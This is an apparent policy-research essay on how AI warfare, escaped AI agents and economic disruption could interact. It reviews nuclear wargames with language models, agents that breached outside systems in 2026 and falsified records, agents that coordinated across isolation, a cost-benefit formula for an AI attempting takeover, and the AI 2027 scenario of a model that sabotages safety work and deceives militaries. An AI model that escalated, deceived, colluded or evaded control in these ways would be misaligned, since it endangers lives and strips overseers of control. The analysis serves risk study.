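| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

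Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest option any model chose was to go back to the starting position, which the models selected 6.9% of the time.

In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons as 17% of the sides it played without a deadline and as every side it played with one. Wars fought at machine speed create deadlines, so a model that seems restrained in a slow test might act very differently when an army most wants its help. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

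Payne also included random accidents, in which the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew that it was one. GPT-5.2's 14% consists of two cases, both caused by accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the game turned each into all-out war. (Payne's footnotes describe these as the model's own choices, but the main text attributes them to accidents.) A small error is more dangerous when the system is already close to the worst option.

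Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis hundreds of times, unlike a real one, to see how a deadline or a few words of the prompt change a model's behaviour and which models are more aggressive under the same rules. They can't use the results to estimate the probability that an AI adviser would start a war, because the models may be treating the crisis as a game. In Payne's version, every game ended with a winner, and a player who loses nothing real in a nuclear exchange has little reason to make concessions. Human experts in wargames aren't risking their lives either, so Lamparth and colleagues' comparison between people and models is more informative than any count of nuclear strikes.

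These experiments test the judgement of systems that might advise a president over hours or days, whereas a flash war between air-defence systems would involve much simpler software and last seconds.

### When nobody is in the aircraft

The best evidence against the fear of escalation comes from wargames about drones. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play a crisis in which an enemy shot down one of their aircraft, which had a crew in some versions and was a drone in others. Players who lost a drone retaliated less severely, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint". When no one has died, leaders face less anger at home and can let the matter drop.

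A real crisis in June 2019 went much the same way. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off at the last moment. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran, but he probably would have been less patient if the Iranians had killed an American crew.

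Part of this should carry over to weapons that have no remote pilot. An autonomous drone has no crew for families to mourn either. A government might also find it easier to back down if it could blame the software. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, for example, both sides could call it a malfunction and avoid a dispute over who had ordered the crossing.

However, the restraint in these cases came from people who had time to find out that nobody had died. Trump changed his mind hours after Iran shot down the drone. By then, an automatic response would already have killed the 150 people, and Iran would have been responding to their deaths. The result also depends on what the weapon was doing. Shooting down a surveillance drone kills nobody on board, but an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a barracks can kill the soldiers inside, and their country may retaliate even though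 the weapon had no crew. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in response.

Claims of malfunction may also lose credibility over time. A government that wanted to test an enemy's defences could send drones on purpose and blame the software each time. After several such incidents, the enemy would have good reason to treat a genuine accident as an attack.

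Another wargame came closer to testing machine speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, describes a game in which experts played out a future crisis in East Asia, with the United States, China and other countries using many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how often. Lin-Greenberg's comparison of similar crises is better evidence, but his players made every decision themselves.

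### Cheaper wars and faster wars

Automated forces could make fighting more common even if each clash were less likely to escalate. Leaders are more willing to send a drone than a pilot on a dangerous mission, because the worst outcome is the loss of a machine. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in survey experiments that Americans were somewhat more supportive of using force with drones than with ground troops. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI may make it harder to judge which side is stronger, so a government could start a war it wrongly expects to win.

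Suppose two rivals have ten armed clashes in a decade and each has a 10% chance of becoming a war, so they can expect one war. If drones double the number of clashes but reduce the chance of war to 4%, they can expect 0.8 wars. If both sides then automate their responses and the chance rises to 8%, they can expect 1.6. With twice as many clashes, automated forces reduce the number of wars only if each clash is less than half as likely to lead to war as before.

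These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the drone wargame results and the fear of a flash war can both be right. Lin-Greenberg measured how people respond to losing a drone when they have time to think. Their response affects the chance that a clash becomes a war, but not the number of clashes or what happens if software responds first.

A fast war might be better or worse than a slow one. If one side's machines destroyed the other's within an hour, the fighting could end with few deaths. But the losing side could also be left with only nuclear weapons and very little time to decide whether to use them.

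## How AI agents that escape control could start or worsen a conflict

A private company's AI agent, like an army's own software, could start a war by accident. The agent could break into another country's computers without anyone telling it to, and the victim might blame a rival government and retaliate. An escaped agent could also make an existing conflict worse. If armies had already connected their weapons and command systems to software, an AI would need far less skill to do great damage than if it had to obtain weapons by itself.

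AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times in 2026, which provides some evidence about how a misunderstanding between states might begin. The argument about connected weapons is still hypothetical.

### How an accident could look like an attack

An escaped agent that breaks into a country's computers could start a war only if that country notices the intrusion, blames a foreign government, and considers it serious enough to justify force. Officials have wrongly suspected a foreign government before. In February 1998, hackers broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, partly because some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and one in Israel.

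An AI agent could be harder to trace than three teenagers. Its developer may not know what it is doing, and investigators can't arrest it or ask it who sent it. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that such a system might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The victim might struggle to tell any of these from an attack its rival had ordered.

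### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying records, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They also breached other services, as Moon reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (2026).

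Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. That month, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

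| Whose AI, and when | Who was affected | When the public learned of it | Who confirmed that AI was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in tests from April | Three organisations | 30 July, three to four months after the earliest test | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, June | An Australian government health portal | September, about three months later | Australia and OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face and some other services | 16 July, three days after the attack ended | OpenAI, which identified its agents on 20 July |
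| OpenAI, summer | US government websites | Late September | OpenAI |

American politicians treated these cases as failures by companies. House Democrats wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking for an explanation, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to the forecasting newsletter Sentinel. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work.

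The Australian case comes closest to the feared scenario because an American company's software broke into a foreign government's system. But Australia is a close ally and had little reason to suspect an American attack. Iran might have reacted very differently. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that the United States and China have a clear way to reassure each other if AI agents got into one side's sensitive infrastructure.

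OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that had only minutes to identify an attacker would have to guess. It would also depend heavily on the developer for information, since in each of these cases the developer confirmed that its AI was involved. If the victim were China and the developer American, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe a company that might be protecting its own government.

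The agents' purpose seems to have been fairly narrow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the software that scored their test worked. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) compares the incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and argues that observers were too quick to treat the incidents as a sign of bad intentions in machines.

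An agent's narrow purpose might not reassure the victim, who sees the break-in and the falsified records but not the agent's reasoning. The incidents show that agents can break into a foreign government's computers by accident. But nobody has reported that the agents took over a military system, and no government is known to have treated the incidents as an attack by another state, blamed the wrong country or used force.

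### How governments respond to hacking

Governments rarely respond to hacking with military force. They are more likely to expel diplomats, bring criminal charges or impose sanctions. The public seems to accept this restraint. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack of comparable size. An escaped agent that only copied some files would therefore be very unlikely to start a war.

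Opponents find it harder to show restraint once they are already fighting. In May 2019, during an exchange of rockets and air strikes, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. An AI agent that disabled a power station during a similar crisis might be much more dangerous than one that did so at a calmer time.

None of the Cold War's smaller wars turned into a direct war between great powers, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to careful crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Rivals could talk to each other, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and had hours to make decisions. An escaped AI agent could leave rivals with less time to decide and with an attacker that neither side knows how to negotiate with.

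Officials can also act hastily on an AI's mistake even when no agent has escaped control. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle, drawing on CNN's reporting, complains that the technology industry paid much more attention to imaginary disasters than to this case.

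The complaint is reasonable because the false report came much closer to causing a clash between nuclear powers than any of the hacking incidents did. But humans were supervising the model, so the case shows how armed forces might react to bad information from AI and does not make an escaped agent more likely.

### Exercises with an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND Corporation exercise that tested how officials might respond to an attack by escaped AI. A total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials, played the president's senior security advisers.

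The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they preferred a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was an escaped AI, they urgently wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread.

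The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If US officials wrongly blamed China for an attack by escaped AI agents, they would be threatening the country whose help they most needed while the agents kept spreading. They might also mistake a Chinese attack for the work of an escaped AI and share sensitive information with the government that had attacked them.

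Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made the players lean towards more aggressive action to prevent them. They also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

The exercise probably made it too easy to suspect AI. It belonged to a series about advanced AI, so the players had more reason to consider an escaped agent than officials in a real crisis would. The organisers also told them the correct answer after a week. Because all the players were advising the United States, the exercise could not show how Chinese leaders would interpret American preparations for war.

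People could also mistake sabotage for an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, with signs of foreign interference appearing later. Officials who had already concluded that it was an accident might have been slow to change their minds.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

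Players in all four RAND runs wanted the United States to set up a back channel to China before such a crisis. The two governments have since agreed to create something similar. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, a much more contentious subject.

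Five days later, after a summit between President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

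Experts interviewed by VOA had different ideas about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides would likely use it if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A break-in like the one in Australia would fit Triolo's description but might not cause enough harm to fit Chan's.

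Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. A low threshold for reporting incidents would help them develop one, because officials would practise by discussing minor ones. But each report would reveal something about a country's AI and its weaknesses to a rival. Triolo also pointed out that governments can't report incidents they don't know about, so both countries would first have to require their AI companies to disclose them.

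The channel has made limited progress since September. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement is broader than the 2024 one between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

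The new principle would not stop an escaped agent from breaking into a foreign network, because nobody would have ordered the intrusion. It might still help if the victim followed it, because a person would then have to approve any major retaliation.

### Why a phone call may not be enough

A rival government's denial is weak evidence, because it would deny responsibility even if it were guilty. Suppose officials discover a serious intrusion and initially think there is a 2% chance that it came from an escaped agent and a 98% chance that a rival ordered it. They then find that the intruder ignored valuable secrets, which they consider four times as likely if an escaped agent was responsible. This raises the odds of an escaped agent from 2:98 to 8:98, which is still only about a 7.5% chance.

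If the rival calls to say that it was an accident, and a guilty government would be just as likely to make that call, the estimate does not change. But suppose the rival hands over records that officials can check, and those records are 20 times as likely to exist if the agent did escape. The odds of an accident then become 160 to 98, or about 62%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a channel would be much more useful if it carried evidence as well as reassurances.

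The evidence may not be available in time, because the developer might want to protect its trade secrets and its government might want to hide what the model can do. The agents might also have falsified the records, as they tried to do at Hugging Face. Officials who knew this was possible would give the records much less weight.

The 2026 incidents could make a genuine explanation easier to believe. If officials initially put the chance of an accident at 10% instead of 2%, the same evidence would raise their estimate to about 90%. Openness about past accidents could therefore help to prevent a war. But, as with drones that supposedly malfunction, it would also give dishonest governments a better excuse.

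Both sides also have to use the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. During one of the RAND runs, players worried that an escaped AI would have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so they wanted a secure way to communicate that did not rely on the same networks.

### When the weapons are already in place

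An escaped AI that tried to use force today would have to steal weapons, build them or get people to fire them. Automated armies would make much of this unnecessary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes managing the danger from an AI by controlling where people deploy it and what they let it do. A failure by an AI that plans deliveries may leave a warehouse out of stock, but a failure by the same AI, with no new capabilities, could kill thousands of people if an army put it in charge of a fleet of armed drones.

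An AI might be able to start or worsen a conflict without permission to fire weapons. US forces prepared to intercept the Chinese ship because of a false report from a model that controlled no weapons. A misaligned AI that learned which reports led commanders to act could exploit their trust by inventing such reports. It would need to be good at deception, but it could do this without breaking into a weapon's software.

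Bales applies a similar argument to society as a whole, claiming that two reasonable objections to the idea of an AI takeover are weaker if society is already in a polycrisis. The first is that a takeover would require an AI with extreme ability and an extreme desire for power. The second is that people will probably avoid building such an AI, or will use other AI tools to stop it.

Bales's first reason is that AI systems might already hold a great deal of power, either because a dictator or a giant company had given them authority or because many organisations had handed over their decisions one at a time. An AI could then take over with less ability, and with less desire for power because the attempt would be less risky. The second reason is that a society in crisis would be worse at recognising the danger, agreeing to act and coordinating a response.

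The link between ability and desire is easier to see with a small calculation. Suppose that an AI weighs its chances, that a successful takeover is worth V to it, and that a failed attempt costs it K, for example because its developers would shut it down. With a probability of success p, an attempt is worthwhile if

pV > (1 − p)K, or p > K/(V + K).

If V is 9 and K is 1, the AI wants power very much and would try to take it as soon as p exceeded 10%. If V is 1 and K is 9, it would wait until p exceeded 90%. If automated weapons and a weakened government raised p from 5% to 50%, the first AI would now try, but the second still would not. An AI that placed no value on power would never try, however easy taking power became.

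A polycrisis therefore makes takeover more likely only if some AI systems are already inclined to seek power. Bales accepts this and presents the argument as support for existing worries about takeover rather than as an independent reason to expect one. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle whether AI systems have this inclination, because the agents' apparent aim was tied to their test. Agents without that inclination could still do terrible damage if they pursued a military task in a way nobody intended.

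If AI systems already made nearly all of society's important decisions, people would have lost most of their control before any takeover. A later takeover might make this loss worse or harder to reverse, but treating it as a whole new loss of control would be double counting.

Bales also suggests that a "confederacy" of AI systems could seize control together. METR's findings partly support this. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and hundreds of them joined the attack. But these agents all came from one company, and it is much less clear that American and Chinese systems would cooperate after their countries had trained them to defeat each other.

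Armies could limit the damage from an escaped AI by keeping their systems on separate networks, but separation has its own dangers. At Minab, an analyst's warning did not reach the main targeting database because the system holding the warning was not connected to it. Commanders therefore have good reasons to connect such systems, but each new connection might give an escaped AI another route to the weapons.

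Bales's point about a weaker response is strongest if a healthy society could have stopped the AI. The RAND exercise had no separate crisis, yet many players thought that current capabilities would be inadequate and that it might be nearly impossible to stop agents that had spread so widely. If they were right, another emergency could hardly reduce the chance of success. A second emergency would matter much more in a smaller incident that a prepared government could contain, such as one where officials had a day to find the affected machines and switch them off.

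A crisis could also make a takeover harder. AI systems need electricity, chips and data centres, which a major war might destroy. An army that expected an attack might guard its networks more carefully. Bales's argument is therefore much more convincing for a long, tense period in which governments give machines more authority while power stations and data centres keep running than for a war that leaves an escaped AI with few working computers.

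## Overloaded governments and scenarios in which all three risks meet

Even if none of them caused another, mass unemployment, automated war and a loss of control could make one another worse just by happening at the same time in a country with little capacity to spare. The government would have to deal with all of them using the same budget, many of the same experts and the same few hours in its leaders' day.

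A standard formula for queues shows how quickly overload can set in. Suppose a crisis office can settle c problems a week, and new problems arrive at a rate of a per week. Under simple assumptions about random arrivals, the average problem takes 1/(c − a) weeks to settle. The table applies this formula to an invented office that can settle 10 problems a week, with each harm adding two new problems a week.

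| What the office has to handle | New problems a week | Average time to settle one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 5 | 1.4 days |
| Ordinary business and mass unemployment | 7 | 2.3 days |
| Ordinary business, mass unemployment and war | 9 | 7 days |
| Ordinary business and all three harms | 11 | The backlog never stops growing |

Unemployment or war alone would add slightly less than a day of delay, but both together would add 5.6 days, three times the sum of their separate delays. If the office could settle 30 problems a week, both together would add just over an hour, almost exactly the sum of their separate delays. This kind of compounding depends on how busy a government already is.

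It also depends on how far the harms really compete for the same things.

| Resource | Mass unemployment | Automated war | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Benefits, and less tax from wages | Weapons and repairs | Replacing computers that an AI has compromised |
| Technical experts | Few | Many, to protect networks and fix weapons | Many, to trace the AI and shut it down |
| Police and soldiers | Policing protests | Fighting | Guarding power stations and data centres |
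| Leaders' attention | For years | All day, while the fighting lasts | All day, at least at first |

War and loss of control would compete most for the same experts, because responding to either takes people who can defend computer networks. Economists who design unemployment benefits don't have the skills to trace an escaped AI agent, so sudden job loss would compete with the other two mainly for money and attention.

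### Four ways to weaken a government's response

Bales argues that AI's harms interact, largely because they could leave society less able to respond to any kind of trouble. He describes four ways this could happen but argues for each only briefly, so each is worth testing on a real case.

AI might weaken the social contract if unemployment and inequality lead to unrest that makes a country harder to govern. Greece went through something similar after 2009. Unemployment passed 27% in 2013, strikes and riots were common, and governments kept changing. When more than 850,000 refugees and migrants arrived by sea in 2015, volunteers and international agencies did much of the work of receiving them. Yet Greece still held elections and collected taxes, and so many arrivals would have strained a richer country too. European lenders also kept it solvent. A country might not find lenders so easily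 if AI were reducing employment everywhere at once.

AI's harms might also overload the institutions that have to deal with them. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. In January 2021 hospitals in England had more than 34,000 Covid patients at once and postponed much other treatment. The government could not quickly buy more capacity. It had built an emergency hospital in a London conference centre with space for up to 4,000 beds, but the hospital treated only about 54 patients in the first wave, largely because it had too few specialist staff.

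Bales separately mentions WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that cost the National Health Service £92 million. It would presumably have done far more harm in January 2021. Ireland had a milder version of this combination in May 2021, when criminals attacked its health service's computers during the pandemic. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to pen and paper, and the service took about four months to restore its systems, but the vaccination programme largely continued. The attack came a few months after the worst of the winter wave, so it put much less strain on the service than it would have if both had hit in the same week.

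Leaders' attention can run out before money does. The public inquiry into Covid heard that British officials put off some of their pandemic planning in 2018 and 2019 because they were preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. Some ministers replied that those preparations had given officials useful practice and improved the supply of medicines. Both could be true, because preparing for one emergency takes people away from preparing for another, but some of what they learn is useful in either.

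A series of disasters can also wear people out. Bales cites research by Ingham and colleagues (2022, 2023) on this "disaster fatigue", including a case study of the Blue Mountains in Australia, where fires, floods and the pandemic came in close succession. We can't tell from one community how much of its exhaustion came from the sequence of disasters and how much from their total size. Evidence from Covid is mixed. Petherick and colleagues (2021) compared surveys from 14 countries and found that people became less careful about keeping their distance, though this partly recovered, while mask-wearing kept rising. People seem to tire of demanding precautions sooner than of easy ones. A government that kept asking firms to shut down their AI systems might therefore lose their cooperation faster than one that asked them to report faults.

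Bales also worries that rich and powerful people would be slow to act because they could protect themselves. A failure that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. For example, Parliament did not fund a proper sewer system for London after cholera killed more than 10,000 Londoners, many of them poor, in 1853 and 1854. In the hot summer of 1858, the smell of sewage in the Thames became unbearable inside Parliament itself, and members passed a law to fund the sewers within weeks. Wealth would protect people from unemployment much better than from an escaped AI that attacked banks or power stations, so elite inaction better explains why governments might neglect displaced workers than why they would ignore a loss of control.

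Finally, AI-generated falsehoods could leave people unable to agree on what is happening. Bales accepts that disinformation had probably had little effect on election results by early 2025, but it can have more effect in an emergency. After a 17-year-old boy murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims online that he was a Muslim asylum seeker helped to set off riots in many towns. Police arrested more than 1,000 people. Prisons were already almost full, so within three weeks the government was holding some defendants in police cells until places became free. But AI played little part in the rumours, and the police restored order in about a week.

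Exhausted capacity has the best support of the four. It also needs the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't depend on how angry people are or whom they believe.

### What a fall in wages would do to public money

Governments depend heavily on taxes on work. In the 2024 fiscal year the US government collected about $4.9 trillion, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Payroll taxes brought in $1.7 trillion and individual income taxes $2.4 trillion. Some of the income tax fell on investments and pensions. If two-thirds of it came from wages, which is roughly their share of the income people report, taxes on work raised

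$1.7 trillion + (2/3 × $2.4 trillion) = $3.3 trillion,

or about 67% of federal revenue.

Suppose AI puts one in ten US workers out of a job and the total wage bill falls by 10%. If tax on wages falls in proportion, the federal government would lose $330 billion a year. Paying $20,000 a year to each of the roughly 16 million people out of work would cost another $320 billion. Raising defence spending of about $850 billion by a fifth would add $170 billion. Together, these changes would add $820 billion to the 2024 deficit, raising it from $1.8 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

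The loss could be larger if AI mostly replaced well-paid office workers, who pay income tax at higher rates. It could also be much smaller, because the government could still tax the money that employers saved. If all of the missing wages, about $1.2 trillion, became company profits, the government would get back about $250 billion at the federal rate of 21%. But *Position*, the paper in favour of taxing AI use, points out that multinational companies can move software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. A country that buys its AI from abroad might get little of the money back.

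A rich country could borrow enough to cover such a gap for a while. The US deficit was $3.1 trillion in 2020, when the economy was smaller, and the government still paid its bills. Covering the gap that way every year would be harder, and a poorer country might be unable to do it for even one year.

For larger changes, *Position* uses a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2025) for the most that taxes on work could raise as a share of the economy:

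(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable income from work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the limit on revenue is 46% of the economy when workers receive 60% of income and 26% when they receive 30%. Federal taxes on work now raise about 11%. On this formula, workers' share could fall to about 12% of income before the limit dropped to that level, but the government would then be taking nearly 95% of wages. Voters would surely object long before that, so the government would have to find something else to tax.

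### When crises build governments and when they break them

Wars and depressions have often left governments stronger. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states developed largely because their rulers needed money and soldiers to fight one another. Between about 1790 and 1830, real wages in Britain stagnated while output per worker grew, and *Position* uses this period as a warning about AI. Britain was also at war with France for most of the years up to 1815. In 1812, while also fighting in Spain, it stationed about 12,000 soldiers in districts where workers known as Luddites were smashing textile machines. The government coped with these competing demands. It had introduced its first income tax in 1799, and it went on to suppress the Luddites and win the war.

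The US federal government grew even more during the Second World War. The number of people paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and federal revenue rose from roughly 7% of the economy to 20%.

Besley and Persson, in *Wars and State Capacity* (2008), help explain why some wars have this effect. They found that countries with a history of wars against other states tended to collect more tax, while countries with a history of civil war collected less. An outside enemy gives people a common reason to pay, whereas in a civil war each side fears that the other will use the money against it. But an outside enemy is not always enough to strengthen a state. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that Latin American wars did little to strengthen states, partly because governments paid for them with loans and customs duties.

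Depressions can also either strengthen governments or overload them. In the 1930s the United States responded to mass unemployment by creating a national system of unemployment insurance. Germany already had one, and it ran out of money as the number of claimants rose. In March 1930 the governing coalition collapsed in a dispute over whether to increase contributions by a fraction of a percentage point. No later government before Hitler had a stable majority in parliament. Germany was also paying war reparations and relying on foreign loans, so unemployment was not the only cause. Still, the case shows that a benefit system can bring down a divided government when a more united one might have raised the contributions.

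The Second World War put Americans to work, which gave the government more taxpayers. Unemployment fell from almost 15% in 1940 to about 1% in 1944. An automated war would probably create far fewer jobs. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argued that the mass armies of the two world wars also made high taxes on the rich seem fair, because ordinary men were risking their lives. Fewer people would find such taxes fair if drones did the fighting. A government facing both AI unemployment and an automated war might therefore have the costs of a war without the new tax revenue that usually comes with one.

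Governments also need time to adapt. Britain had more than twenty years to adjust its taxes to war with France, but a government could hardly create a new tax or train new experts in the days after an AI system escaped. Nor does a stronger state guarantee a good outcome. Bales suggests that AI could strengthen some governments and weaken others, or weaken a government first and then help an authoritarian one replace it.

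### Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040, in a world full of AI assistants and connected devices. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Governments have tried to give everyone a basic income, but companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival economic blocs, surveillance is everywhere, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fakes.

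In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and years of propaganda make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the tables for this scenario and the next, a "supported" link has good evidence from comparable cases, a "disputed" link has weak or mixed evidence, and an "assumed" link is taken as true because the scenario depends on it.

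| Link in the scenario | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates nearly 40% of jobs without creating enough new ones | Assumed | AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026 |
| Governments fail to support people without work | Disputed | Companies do resist taxes, but Britain helped to pay wages in 11.7 million jobs during Covid |
| A cyberattack blacks out grids on three continents | Assumed | Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, but only for hours |
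| Long blackouts cause an economic crash | Supported | Most factories, shops and payments need electricity |
| The blackouts and the crash lead to riots | Disputed | Some cities have stayed calm in blackouts and others have not |
| Unrest stops governments from working together | Disputed | During Covid, countries competed for masks and vaccines but also shared research |
| Regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Disputed | Evidence that unrest at home leads to war abroad is weak |

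New York's blackouts are the best real comparison for the scenario's central idea, that the same shock does more damage to a society already in trouble. The city stayed mostly calm when the power failed in 1965 and 2003. In July 1977, looters and arsonists attacked more than 1,600 shops, and police arrested over 3,700 people. Unemployment was high that summer, and the city had laid off thousands of police officers during a budget crisis two years earlier. Job loss and weak public finances may therefore have made the blackout much worse. But the 1977 failure also began after dark on a very hot night, which gave looters an opportunity they lacked in the other two. The 1977 violence also ended with the blackout and didn't start anything larger.

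Kasirzadeh's scenario only partly combines the three harms. War comes at the end, and nobody identifies who or what launched the cyberattack, so it might be a loss of control or an ordinary crime. Unemployment worsens the attack's consequences but does not cause the attack. A blackout across three continents would be a disaster even at full employment, and we can't tell from the scenario how much less severe it would have been.

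She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also let regions help each other, so the scenario would be more persuasive if some part of the world had kept its electricity and tried to help the rest.

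### Rivalry and misalignment in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, which makes the race closer. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research. Safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because DeepCent is only two months behind.

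Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests instead of people's. In 2028 this successor convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a misaligned Chinese AI makes the same argument to Beijing about America. Both countries arm quickly and give AI more control over their forces. The two AIs agree on a false peace and merge into a single system, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

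| Link in the scenario | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China steals a leading AI model and narrows the gap | Assumed | States often steal technology, but the story needs this particular theft to succeed |
| AI improves itself until it far surpasses people, within about a year | Assumed | AI already does much of the coding at AI companies, but people still direct the research |
| The AI develops goals of its own and hides them | Disputed | Models have deceived people in experiments, but not so consistently or so skilfully |
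| Rivalry persuades people to keep using an AI they suspect | Disputed | Models of AI races predict this, but companies paused some work after incidents in 2026 |
| AI advisers persuade both sides to arm and to remove human control | Disputed | A false AI report led US forces to prepare to intercept a ship, but both governments say people should make major military decisions |
| The AI gains enough factories and weapons to survive without people | Assumed | Robots are still rare and depend on human workers |

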